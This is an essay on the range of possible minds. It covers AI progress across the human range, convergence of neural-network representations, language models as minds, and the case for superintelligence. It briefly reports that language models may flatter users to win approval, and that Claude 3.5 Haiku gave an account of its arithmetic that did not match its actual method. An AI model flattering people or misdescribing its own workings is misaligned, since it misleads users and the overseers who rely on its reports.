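Language models have crossed parts of the human range much faster. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. A computer science student who did not particularly like mathematics got about 40% of a sample right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Google's Minerva passed 50% in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 got about 95% of a sample of 500 problems in September 2024. AI systems therefore went from beating the student's score to beating the medallist's in a little over two years. This comparison uses only two people, neither of them a beginner, and some of the problems may have been in the models' training text.

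The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so a model can't have seen the answers. In July 2024 two DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, systems from OpenAI and DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold, working from the problems in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Several teenage contestants still scored higher. Since then AI systems have moved from contests to research mathematics.

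These crossings took years rather than decades, but still longer than some people had expected. In Alexander's retelling of Yudkowsky's argument, a machine might reach the level of an average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein's level the next day.

### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the chart with the "tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein" had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, partly out of youthful idealism. But he added that AI had crossed it in less than 7% of its 75-year history, or about five years. He also thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

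Yudkowsky also mentioned that he had won one of the few clear bets anyone had made with him on the subject, apparently about whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025. He had put the chance at 16% or more, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had put it at 8%. The win counts only slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, since both thought a gold medal unlikely and their estimates differed only by a factor of two.

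The concession puzzled some readers, who thought the chart's point was the empty line to the right of Einstein, which no delay in AI could refute. One critic who had called the chart an obvious mistake then withdrew the criticism as sloppy. Yudkowsky told the critic there was no need, because he had meant that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. He had not been talking about the space above Einstein.

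The chart had therefore come to stand for two claims, that AI will pass quickly through the human range and that minds far more capable than Einstein's are possible. A machine could take 50 years to cross the human range and then keep improving for thousands more, or cross it in a day and reach a limit just above it. The slow crossings are evidence against the first claim, at least for the methods people have used so far, but they are not evidence for or against the second.

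### Did the machines cross the range that people differ in?

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders think language models are a misleading test even of the claim about time. The internet holds so much ordinary human writing that a model trained to imitate it quickly reaches something like an ordinary human level. Examples of exceptional thinking are much scarcer, so on this view progress slows beyond that level because researchers have to find other ways to improve the model. A system that did not rely on imitation might still cross the human range without slowing down, as AlphaZero did in chess.

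Measurements suggest that progress sped up after models reached the ordinary level, whereas this argument might lead us to expect a slowdown. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the recent figures by up to 20%, which does not reverse the speed-up. But from 2024 developers also relied more on training that rewards correct answers, so the later systems were no longer just imitating. Progress may have sped up because they stopped relying on human examples, roughly as the defenders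 predicted.

Another defence is that the models make up for mediocre intelligence with vast knowledge. A person improves far more from 1,000 games of chess or Go than a program does, but the program can play millions. If Einstein differed from other people mainly in how much he could work out from little evidence, a system that relies on knowledge may not have crossed the range between them at all. The evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because programs can easily generate more games by playing themselves, so researchers have had little reason to make them learn from fewer. Game-playing networks are also much smaller than language models, and smaller networks generally learn less from each example. Knowledge and intelligence may not be separable anyway, since much of what makes people good at solving problems is knowing methods that have worked before.

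The models' abilities are also very uneven. They can surpass experts at one task and make mistakes that a child would not make at another. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against ranking AI systems and people on a single scale. A system may have outstanding general intelligence despite making a foolish mistake, or score high on an IQ test without having broad abilities.

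Uneven AI progress could make a narrow human range look wide. Suppose human intelligence consists of ten abilities, and AI takes two years to cross the human range in each. Crossing all ten at once would take two years, but crossing them one after another would take 20, and AI's average score would be within the human range for most of that time.

Alexander was still surprised that the averages fell within the human range so often. Chess is also hard to explain this way, because it is one game with one rating. People could still beat computers at some parts of chess for years after Kasparov's defeat. But programs took four decades to get from beginner to Kasparov's level, and early on they were mostly just bad at chess, rather than far ahead of people at some parts and behind at others.

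## How much of what is possible have evolution and engineering produced?

Octopuses and people are different, but both think with neurons, evolved by natural selection and have to keep a body alive. If minds without any of these features are possible, the minds of octopuses and people may be similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

### A biased sample

Studying another animal species may extend the known range of evolved minds, but it can't show what a mind would be like if natural selection had never shaped it. In the same way, someone who measured only professional basketball players would never find out how short an adult can be.

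Animals are also a smaller sample than the number of species suggests, because related species inherit the same parts. Octopus and human neurons both use dopamine and serotonin as signals, presumably because their common ancestor did. When the two lineages evolve a similar circuit, it could be because few circuits would work or because both started with the same parts. Biologists disagree about whether comb jellies, which are transparent sea animals, evolved neurons separately from other animals. If they did, biologists would have a second starting point to study.

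Living things can process information without neurons. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that forms a network of tubes. In 2016 Romain Boisseau and colleagues made slime moulds cross a bridge containing quinine or caffeine to reach food. The moulds hesitated at first but crossed more readily over the following days, so they had learned to ignore something unpleasant but harmless. This is about the simplest kind of learning, and it makes *Physarum* a borderline case of a mind.

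A slime mould can also find a short route through a maze between two pieces of food. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, explain this through the cost of moving fluid along the tubes:

cost = ½ × Σ (*L* / *D*) × *Q*²

where *L* is the length of a tube, *D* is how easily fluid flows through it, and *Q* is the flow. Suppose that two equally wide tubes connect the food, and one is three times as long as the other. The cost is lowest when three-quarters of the fluid takes the short tube. Tubes that carry more fluid grow wider, which draws in still more fluid, until nearly all of it takes the short route. The mould never has to compare the two routes. The experimenter's maze does part of the work, because its walls limit where the tubes can go.

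### Maps with large gaps

Solé and colleagues drew three maps of the kinds of cognition that exist. The first covers bacteria, slime moulds and other living things without a nervous system, as well as small structures grown from animal cells. The second covers machines and animals with nervous systems, and the third covers people working with AI systems. On all three maps, the known cases form clusters separated by large empty regions.

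The second map has axes for computational complexity, interaction and agency. Interaction is how strongly the individuals in a group affect each other. An ant colony ranks high on this axis although each ant is fairly simple. A honeybee colony also ranks high, but it has more agency because individual bees learn and remember.

Agency here means how far a system acts to keep itself going. The paper suggests a formula for it. Let *V* be how far a system is from falling apart, for example by starving. Let *π* be the rule by which it chooses its actions, and *J* the total of *V* that it can expect over some period if it follows that rule. Then

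agency = |∂*J* / ∂*π*|

which is how much the system's prospects change when its rule changes. A bacterium that stopped swimming towards food would starve, so its actions matter a great deal to its survival. A chess program that plays badly keeps running, and its owner can copy it or restart it at any time.

Machines cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, with a wide gap between them and animals. Solé and colleagues think the gap exists because people set machines' goals and machines lose nothing when they fail. That is plausible, but the gap also follows fairly directly from their definition of agency. If agency meant pursuing any goal, whoever set it, many machines would move closer to the animals. The paper also doesn't calculate agency for anything on the map, so the positions are a matter of judgement.

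Engineers have tried to build machines with more agency. In the late 1940s W. Grey Walter made robot "tortoises" whose few simple circuits produced surprisingly varied behaviour. Ross Ashby built a device that, whenever it left a safe range, changed its own settings at random until it became stable again. More recently, researchers have connected living neurons in a dish to robot bodies, so that the neurons receive signals from the robots' sensors and help steer them. These neurons are fragile, and the robots can do very little.

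A region on a map may be empty because such minds are impossible, or because evolution and engineering haven't produced them yet. Evolution can only modify what already exists, and it favours designs that save energy. Engineers tend to use familiar materials and methods. Solé and colleagues say the gaps on the map of life without neurons show what hasn't evolved or been built yet, rather than what can't exist. On the third map, the region for AI systems that could hold long, abstract conversations with people stayed largely empty until large language models arrived. This shows that a gap isn't always a limit, though it doesn't tell us which of the others will close.

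The maps can't show what fraction of possible minds exist because positions on them are only relative. Solé and colleagues state that the maps are not metric, so we can't measure distances on them, just as we can't between IQ scores. The choice of axes is also loose. One axis of the third map is human control over the AI system in the paper's text, but human cognitive complexity in the caption.

### Similar circuits in distant animals

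Most of the designs counted as possible minds wouldn't work. If the ones that do work tend to resemble each other, the range of workable minds could be much narrower than the full set. Biologists can look for signs of this by comparing distantly related lineages that faced the same problem.

The vertical lobe in octopuses and the hippocampus in mammals are parts of the brain that are important for forming memories. In both, incoming fibres spread their signals over a much larger number of small cells, which pass them on to fewer, larger cells. Spreading the signals may help an animal keep similar experiences apart. In 2003 Benny Hochner and colleagues applied bursts of electricity to slices of the vertical lobe and found that connections stayed stronger afterwards, as they do in the hippocampus. In 2008 Tal Shomrat and colleagues interfered with this strengthening in living octopuses, which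 then had worse long-term memory.

Most small cells in the octopus's vertical lobe, however, receive only one incoming connection, while the corresponding cells in the hippocampus receive thousands. In the best-studied part of the hippocampus, strengthening connections depends on a molecule called the NMDA receptor, but in the octopus it mostly doesn't. Two animals with similar memory circuits can also differ in what they sense, remember and want.

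Birds and mammals both inherited a pallium, but two studies from 2025 suggest that they evolved some of its circuits separately. In both groups, signals from the senses pass through a similar series of stations in the pallium. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared how these circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice, and found that the neurons form in different places and at different times. If birds and mammals had inherited the whole circuit, we would expect those places and times to correspond.

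Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues compared which genes are active in the brain cells of chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most of their types of inhibitory neuron, which make other cells less active, with mammals and reptiles. Many of the excitatory neurons, which make other cells more active, have diverged. Birds and mammals therefore evolved similar circuits partly from the same inherited cells, which may have made the circuits easier to evolve twice. Two completely separate origins would be stronger evidence that an able mind needs this kind of circuit.

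The 2025 studies measured development and gene activity, so they don't show how alike the animals' thinking is. Barton and Barrett warn against assuming that similar behaviour comes from a similar process. The reverse assumption is also risky, because similar circuits may serve different behaviour. The evidence from brains suggests that some parts of a mind have few good designs, but it doesn't show that whole minds do.

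### Do artificial networks end up alike?

Artificial neural networks allow a different test, because researchers can train two of them separately and compare the results. A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and usually gives similar items similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared representation of reality, whatever data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, pictures and text are like those shadows, because the same world produces both.

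They first compared 78 vision models, using pictures of places. Models that did well on a range of visual tasks resembled each other more than weak models did. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar. For its caption, they found the ten others that a language model treated as most similar. The score was the share of the ten pictures whose captions were also among the ten captions.

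Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours with 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

They also had a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn to treat two things as similar if they occur together more often than chance would predict:

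similarity = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

Suppose rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of scenes. By chance, they would appear together in 1%. If they appear together in 5%, their similarity is log 5. A network that learns from photographs and one that learns from descriptions would get the same number if neither source lost any information. But real captions leave out most of what is in a photograph, and a photograph can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example a reviewer gave the researchers.

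Another argument is that a network that has to do many tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from. This is probably true, but the remaining representations need not be similar. For example, only two integers, 100 and -100, give 10,000 when squared, and they are 200 apart.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found much stronger agreement among models that all handle text. They trained a program to translate one model's representations into another's without any matching examples, so it had to rely on the overall arrangement of the representations. This is a little like matching two unlabelled maps by the pattern of their towns. In 18 of the 20 translation directions between five models, the program picked out the right text from about 8,000 more than 90% of the time.

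Three of those models came from an earlier model called BERT, and their representations almost always matched before any translation. The other pairs are better evidence of convergence, because without translation the program would have matched almost none of their texts. But accuracy for one of these pairs fell from 84% to 1% on hospital records, which differed from the training text. All the models had also learned from text, with similar training aims, and the claim of convergence covered only models like these.

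Tests in 2026 have made the agreement between picture and text networks look weaker. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can seem more alike by chance. Researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, so networks with more layers get more chances at a lucky match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and measured how much similarity remained.

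After the correction, the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. As the language models' ability rose, the networks seemed to place more of the same items close together, but the distances between items did not seem to become more similar.

Which items count as "close together" also depends on what else is in the collection. In a small collection, the nearest match for a picture of a car may be almost any other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) used collections of up to 15 million pictures. With that many, the nearest match in a vision model might be a car in the same pose, while the nearest match in a language model might be a caption about the same model of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they no longer agree.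 The networks shared broad categories but arranged the items within them differently.

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) got higher scores by using more informative captions. The first two rows below come from Koepke and colleagues, and the last two from Herbst and colleagues.

| Models compared | Collection | Neighbours in common, out of 10 |
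|---|---|---|
| Vision and language | 1,024 Wikipedia pictures | 1.35 |
| Vision and language | 15 million web pictures | 0.08 |
| Vision and language | 1,024 pictures with informative captions | just over 3 |
| Two models of the same type | 1,024 pictures or captions | about 5 |

Herbst and colleagues also found that, with detailed captions, language models with more general knowledge agreed more with vision models (a correlation of 0.66). They found no significant link between this agreement and skill at mathematics problems. Language models can evidently improve at some things without their representations of captions becoming more like vision models' representations of pictures.

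Bigger models may not close the remaining gap between how vision and language models represent the world. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that the gap comes from the data. In one of their examples, a vision model gave two city scenes a similarity of 0.96, but their captions scored only 0.44 because one described red buses and the other a spire at night. They also tested analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models had the answer among their top ten guesses more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%. This is not surprising, because it is hard to show a country in a photograph. If the information available to a network limits how it can represent the world, animals with very different senses may also represent the world differently.

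Networks may form similar representations partly because people design them and shape their training data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build human-like systems, and that certain designs succeed because they suit the available computer chips. They also reproduced a finding that models trained only on text arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours. Counting which colours occur together in photographs gives a similar arrangement. But people wrote the text, and engineers designed colour cameras around the three types of colour-sensitive cell in human eyes. A network that learned from an octopus's eyes might arrange the same scenes differently.

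Comparing brains directly would avoid some of these problems. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes a way to look for a shared arrangement in brain recordings without taking that arrangement from a neural network. But human brains are all built on nearly the same plan, so agreement between them would tell us little about other kinds of mind.

### A sample from outside biology

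Language models have no living neurons, no ancestors that had to survive and no body to keep alive. In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that this makes them a fundamentally different kind of intelligence from animals, which he thinks occupy a single point or "a little cloud" in the space of possible minds. He thinks the most important difference is the pressure that shaped each kind. Animals evolved fear, a desire for status and a close interest in each other because these helped them to survive and breed. Language models mostly learn to imitate human text. Developers then train them to solve set problems and favour the versions that users like.

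Karpathy uses this to explain some of the models' odd behaviour. A model may flatter people because flattery wins their approval. It may also do well at difficult tasks and still miscount the letters in "strawberry", because failing at one task doesn't mean death, whereas an animal with such uneven abilities might not live long.

However, different pressures don't always produce different results, and some of these pressures make models more like people. Modelling what people believe, want and fear helps a system predict their writing. Karpathy accepts that language models are still "rooted" in what people have made, and for that reason calls this first contact with non-animal intelligence "muddled and confusing". We can't treat language models as an independent sample, because they learned from the human minds we want to compare them with.

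Their behaviour shows both influences. In 2024 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave language models and people the same logic problems. Both the models and the people were more likely to accept an argument, valid or not, if its conclusion was believable. The same year, Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A careful person who decoded one letter at a time would do about equally well on both kinds of sentence. McCoy's team had expected this weakness in a system trained to predict text, and later found a milder version in OpenAI's o1.

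Looking inside a model can reveal differences that don't show in its answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the size of the answer while another calculated the last digit, 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its explanation was the method taught in school, carrying the one. The model learned that explanation from human text but probably developed its actual method during training. A person could also combine an estimate with the last digit, so the method isn't completely alien, and people often explain their own thinking wrongly too.

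### Are language models minds?

Language models are evidence about the variety of minds only if they are minds. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) is wary of saying that a simple chatbot has beliefs, because it can't check its words against the world and correct them. He prefers to say that it plays the role of someone with beliefs. Any claim it makes to want to survive is also part of the role, because it has no body or personal history and so no self to preserve.

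A chatbot may not even play one fixed role. It chooses each word partly at random, so a user can return to an earlier point in a conversation and get a different continuation. In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may answer every question without having chosen one. If the user returns to the same point several times and asks it to reveal the object, it may name a different one each time.

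Shanahan also thinks that the more a chatbot can do, the less need there is to describe its behavior as role play. A system that can look things up has some means of checking what it says, and one that plans a purchase and then makes it has carried out its plan in the real world. In such cases, Shanahan sees little difference between pretending to have a goal and having one, though he still denies that the system has desires of its own.

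If a mind only has to learn and choose actions, many language models qualify. They learn during training, and within a conversation they can pick up a new rule from a few examples, even though their stored connections stay fixed. Someone who thinks a mind also needs beliefs about the world or conscious experience can reasonably exclude them. For that person, the best evidence that minds differ in kind still comes from animals. On the broader definition, language models show that a mind can use language without having a body or a childhood, although the models learned from people who had both.

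### A player that learned without people

AlphaZero is narrower than a language model, but it is a better sample in one way, because it learned chess only by playing itself. Any resemblance to human players therefore can't come from copying them.

In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that they could read many human chess ideas, such as king safety, from the activity inside AlphaZero's network. The network had come to represent some features that people had taken centuries to describe, though it had learned them differently. Early in its training AlphaZero tried many opening moves and then narrowed its choice, whereas recorded human games started with a few favourites and became more varied.

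AlphaZero also learned chess patterns that people hadn't. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its network for patterns missing from human games and turned them into practice positions for four grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters solved more positions of the same kind. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, which probably makes it easier for different players to discover the same things, but AlphaZero still found ideas that were new to some of the world's best players.

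## Could minds exist far above the human range?

AlphaZero was highly skilled, but only at board games. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for a mind that greatly outperforms the best people in almost every field. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he described three possible forms. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

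### A thousand years in one

Imagine a mind that works exactly like a particular person's but runs 1,000 times faster. In one calendar year it has

1 year × 1,000 = 1,000 years

of thinking time. A single eight-hour day gives it 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a mind that runs 10,000 times faster than a brain and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic works, since five hours would give it 50,000 hours of work. He also imagines it watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours, but a cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, so the fall would seem to last only a little over an hour.

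A fast mind still has to wait for the rest of the world. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that speeding up nine-tenths of a process can make the whole at most ten times faster. If *w* is the share of a project that can't go any faster, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *s*)

Suppose a chemist spends 10% of a project waiting for reactions to finish. If she thought 1,000 times faster, she would complete the project only about 9.9 times faster. If waiting took up 1% of the project, she would complete it about 91 times faster. A mathematician who needs no experiments would work the full 1,000 times faster, so a very fast mind would have its greatest advantage in subjects like mathematics.

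Speed also can't supply a mechanism that a mind lacks, such as the ability to plan in Sloman's purely reactive insect.

### More minds, or better ones

Companies and scientific fields already do things that no individual could. Bostrom's collective superintelligence would do the same on a larger scale or with better organisation. It suits work that divides into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives searching the internet as an example of work that doesn't divide well. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only somewhat faster than one.

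Adding people doesn't always help much. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move online and voted on it. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone, but Kasparov, the best individual player, still won.

One participant in the reading group estimated that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. If that is right, a better-organised collective could achieve far more with the same members. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, in which case reorganisation would help much less. The participants had no data to distinguish between these explanations.

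Machines would make unusually good members of a collective. Engineers could easily copy a trained machine, whereas people have to train each new colleague from the beginning. The copies could also share goals and perhaps memories.

Quality is the hardest of the three forms to define. Bostrom compares it to the difference between people and other animals, or between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it. People with face blindness, for example, can't recognise a friend at a glance as most people can. A mind could conceivably take in a long computer program as easily as we take in a face. We can't list the abilities of this kind that we lack, so we can't tell how many are possible.

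### What fits in a skull

The physical case for minds above ours is that brains face limits that computers do not. According to *Scales*, a book chapter on simulated human minds, nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals in circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light. That is over a million times faster than the fastest nerve fibre.

Signal speed affects how large a mind can be. A signal travelling at 120 metres per second crosses a brain 15 centimetres long in 1.25 milliseconds. In the same time, a signal at half the speed of light travels almost 190 kilometres. A computer the size of a small country could therefore pass messages from end to end in as little time as a brain does.

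Brains can't easily pack more into the space they have, either. Thinner nerve fibres would save room and energy, but Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that human fibres may already be about as thin as possible. The channels that carry a signal along a fibre sometimes open at random, and in a much thinner fibre this could set off false signals.

Computers don't have the advantage on every measure. The figures for power and memory below come from *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of what computer engineers can still learn from brains.

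| | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | 0.5 to 120 m/s | about 150 million m/s |
| Power | about 20 watts | hundreds of watts for one AI processor |
| Long-term memory | 59 to 590 terabytes | at most 0.288 terabytes in one AI processor |
| Size | has to fit in a skull | can fill a building |

The brain seems far more economical, but Olin-Ammentorp also compared the energy needed for each word. A person speaks about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses

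20 × 60 / 200 = 6 joules per word

Twelve language models running on common AI processors used less than that. But they did so by answering many users at once. A processor uses a lot of energy just to fetch the model from memory, and it can share that cost among all the requests it handles together:

energy per word = *m* + *k* / *b*

where *k* is the cost of fetching the model, *b* is the number of requests and *m* is the extra cost of each one. If *k* is 100 units and *m* is 1, a word costs 101 units when the processor serves one user and 2 units when it serves 100. A machine following a single line of thought would lose most of this saving. Training is expensive too. By Olin-Ammentorp's estimate, training a fairly small language model takes as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years.

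A machine can make up for inefficiency with size. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. If its computers needed 1,000 times as much energy as a brain for the same work, it could still do the work of 5,000 brains. Engineers can also connect processors to get more memory. About 200 to 2,000 of the largest processors in the table would match the brain's estimated storage.

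Nobody knows how much computing a brain does. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and concluded that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match human performance. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could already do about 400 times as many. Carlsmith put the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ operations per second at under 10%. If one did, Fugaku would have been at least 2,500 times too slow.

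All these estimates assume the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create. Elephants have more neurons than people but are not cleverer. The physical figures show that a machine could have far more speed, power and space than a brain, but how much ability it would gain from them depends on its design.

### Why evolution did not make us cleverer

If greater intelligence were possible and useful, natural selection might already have produced it. Hills and Hertwig (2011) argued in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* that it hasn't because improving one mental trait often makes something else worse. Larger heads make birth more dangerous. Stronger concentration helps with a dull task but makes a person slower to notice anything else. The Russian memory performer Solomon Shereshevsky could recall lists years after hearing them, but had trouble recognising faces because he noticed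 how much their expressions changed.

Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had already suggested a reply in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), which is that a trade-off our ancestors faced may no longer apply. The brain uses about a fifth of a resting body's energy, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce but matters little when it is plentiful. Machines also avoid the limit that the mother's pelvis places on the size of a baby's head.

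The drawbacks of concentration and perfect memory are harder to dismiss, because they come with the tasks themselves. Any mind that attends closely to one thing has less attention for others, and any mind that stores every detail has to find the ones that matter. A machine could reduce these trade-offs by running one copy that concentrates and another that watches for other things. Hills and Hertwig therefore give a good reason why people aren't much cleverer than they are, but a weaker reason to think that machines couldn't be.

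### "As far above us as we are above apes"

Writers often describe a quality superintelligence as a mind that is as far above us as we are above apes. The philosopher David Chalmers considered a more extreme machine, at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. These are only comparisons, since no scale measures such distances.

The comparison with apes is persuasive because the biological difference is small. A human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's and about four times the mass. Natural selection produced the difference in a few million years, without foresight. If a change that small led from termite-fishing sticks to spacecraft, another might matter just as much. We can't imagine the result, for the same reason that no chimpanzee could have described the abilities it lacked.

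Bostrom adds that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", in a line quoted on organism.earth. He thinks we filled that role because we got there first. If intelligence rose gradually, the first species able to build a civilisation would be only just intelligent enough. This is a good reason to doubt that we are at the upper limit of intelligence, but we can't work out from it how far above us that limit is.

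The comparison is much weaker if the step from ape to human crossed a threshold that a species can cross only once. Someone who learns to read gains access to every book in the library, and later learning to read twice as fast is useful but doesn't give them access to more books. Language, or the ability to build up knowledge over generations, may have been such a threshold.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) make a similar comparison with computers in *The end of science*. An adding machine can do only a few kinds of calculation, while a universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. No later computer can be more universal. Other animals may have fixed limits like an adding machine's, while people can keep extending what they think about. If so, a superhuman mind would differ from ours as a fast computer differs from a slow one.

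A difference only in speed and memory could still be enormous. In 1950, the first computer to forecast the weather took about 24 hours to predict the next 24 hours. With enough memory and time, a machine of that kind could do anything a modern computer can, but a modern computer is fast enough to finish the forecast before the weather arrives.

We know of only one case in which animals like apes evolved into animals that build spacecraft, so we can't tell whether it was a unique event or one of a series. Sloman's view that the space of minds has many discontinuities makes further thresholds plausible, but nobody has identified one above the human level.

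### Could people understand everything?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks there are no further thresholds. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argued that people can understand anything that can be explained. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

*David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply that if our brains lack speed or memory, computers can provide both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. Deutsch thinks that saying our brains lack something no automation could supply amounts to saying that the world can't be explained. On this view, other minds could be faster than ours or remember more, but they couldn't understand a kind of thing that we can't.

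He relies on Alan Turing's discovery that a universal computer can imitate any other computer by following its program one step at a time. A patient person with enough paper can follow the program too. If thinking is a kind of computation, a person could in principle reproduce every step of an alien's thoughts.

Carlsmith estimated that each second of brain activity takes 10¹⁵ operations. In practice, then, someone doing one operation a second by hand could need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of another mind's thinking.

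A person can also follow steps without understanding them. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* includes the objection that a child in kindergarten could learn to carry out every basic operation of a computer without knowing what the operations were for or being able to work them out again after forgetting them. Deutsch could answer that children grow up and learn the explanations, but adults face a milder version of the same difficulty. People can keep only about four separate items in mind at once. They can write down a hundred more, but they still have to look at them a few at a time, and they might check every line of an argument without seeing why it works.

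Learning also takes time. If a theory took 150 years to learn, no unaided person would understand it, even if each lesson were easy. Specialists could divide it between them and use it, but none of them would understand all of it.

Deutsch proposes overcoming such limits by using technology to add speed and memory. That may work, but the resulting person would be far outside the present human range. His argument, if it succeeds, limits how minds can differ in kind but not how much they can differ in capability, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours would outperform us at almost any task with a deadline.

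### Truths that may be closed to us

Some philosophers reject Deutsch's conclusion and think people can't grasp certain truths, just as dogs can't grasp prime numbers. Boudry and colleagues describe several versions of this view. Noam Chomsky thinks our scientific ability has a biological structure, so some questions will always be mysteries to us. Jerry Fodor argued that the structure of any finite mind limits what it can represent. Colin McGinn, who introduced the term "cognitive closure", thinks we understand things by breaking them into parts that interact according to laws. He says we can't understand consciousness this way.

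Fodor's version applies to a superintelligence as much as to us. Each kind of mind would have its own blind spots, and a superintelligence that understood consciousness might miss something that we find easy. The two minds would differ in kind, and neither would necessarily be above the other.

Boudry and colleagues reply that these philosophers confuse being unable to find a correct theory with having one but being unable to grasp it intuitively. Nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, but mathematicians can calculate that it has 16 corners. Physicists likewise find quantum mechanics hard to make sense of, but they use it to make extremely accurate predictions.

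They also object that the philosophers consider only what one brain can do on its own. We can't see ultraviolet light, but we have built instruments that detect it. Writing, mathematics and computers extend thought in the same way, and large groups of scientists understand things that no member understands completely. Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited 40,000 years ago and concluded that humans, having evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, could never understand curved space-time. Humans now understand it, though their brains have barely changed since then.

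Boudry and colleagues expect that if human knowledge has a limit, progress will slow gradually rather than stop suddenly, with each advance harder than the one before. This answers McGinn well, because he would need to know a great deal about consciousness to be sure that nobody will ever explain it. But they also want their opponents to show that no possible combination of tools would help, which nobody could show even if it were true.

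Minds above ours could also exist if the limits on understanding are like a swamp that slows a mind down, since a mind with more speed and memory might get much further before it slowed. If the tools we use to extend our understanding include an AI that finds and checks a theory by itself, it is doubtful that people are the ones who understand the theory.

### Tasks with a best possible score

No mind, however able, can do better than perfect play. In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw. A child can learn to play without mistakes in an afternoon, so a superintelligence playing that child would draw every game.

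Draughts has a ceiling too, though it took much longer to find. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team, which had built the program Chinook, proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and the team had begun its calculations in 1989. Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in the last four decades of his career, so he must have been close to the ceiling.

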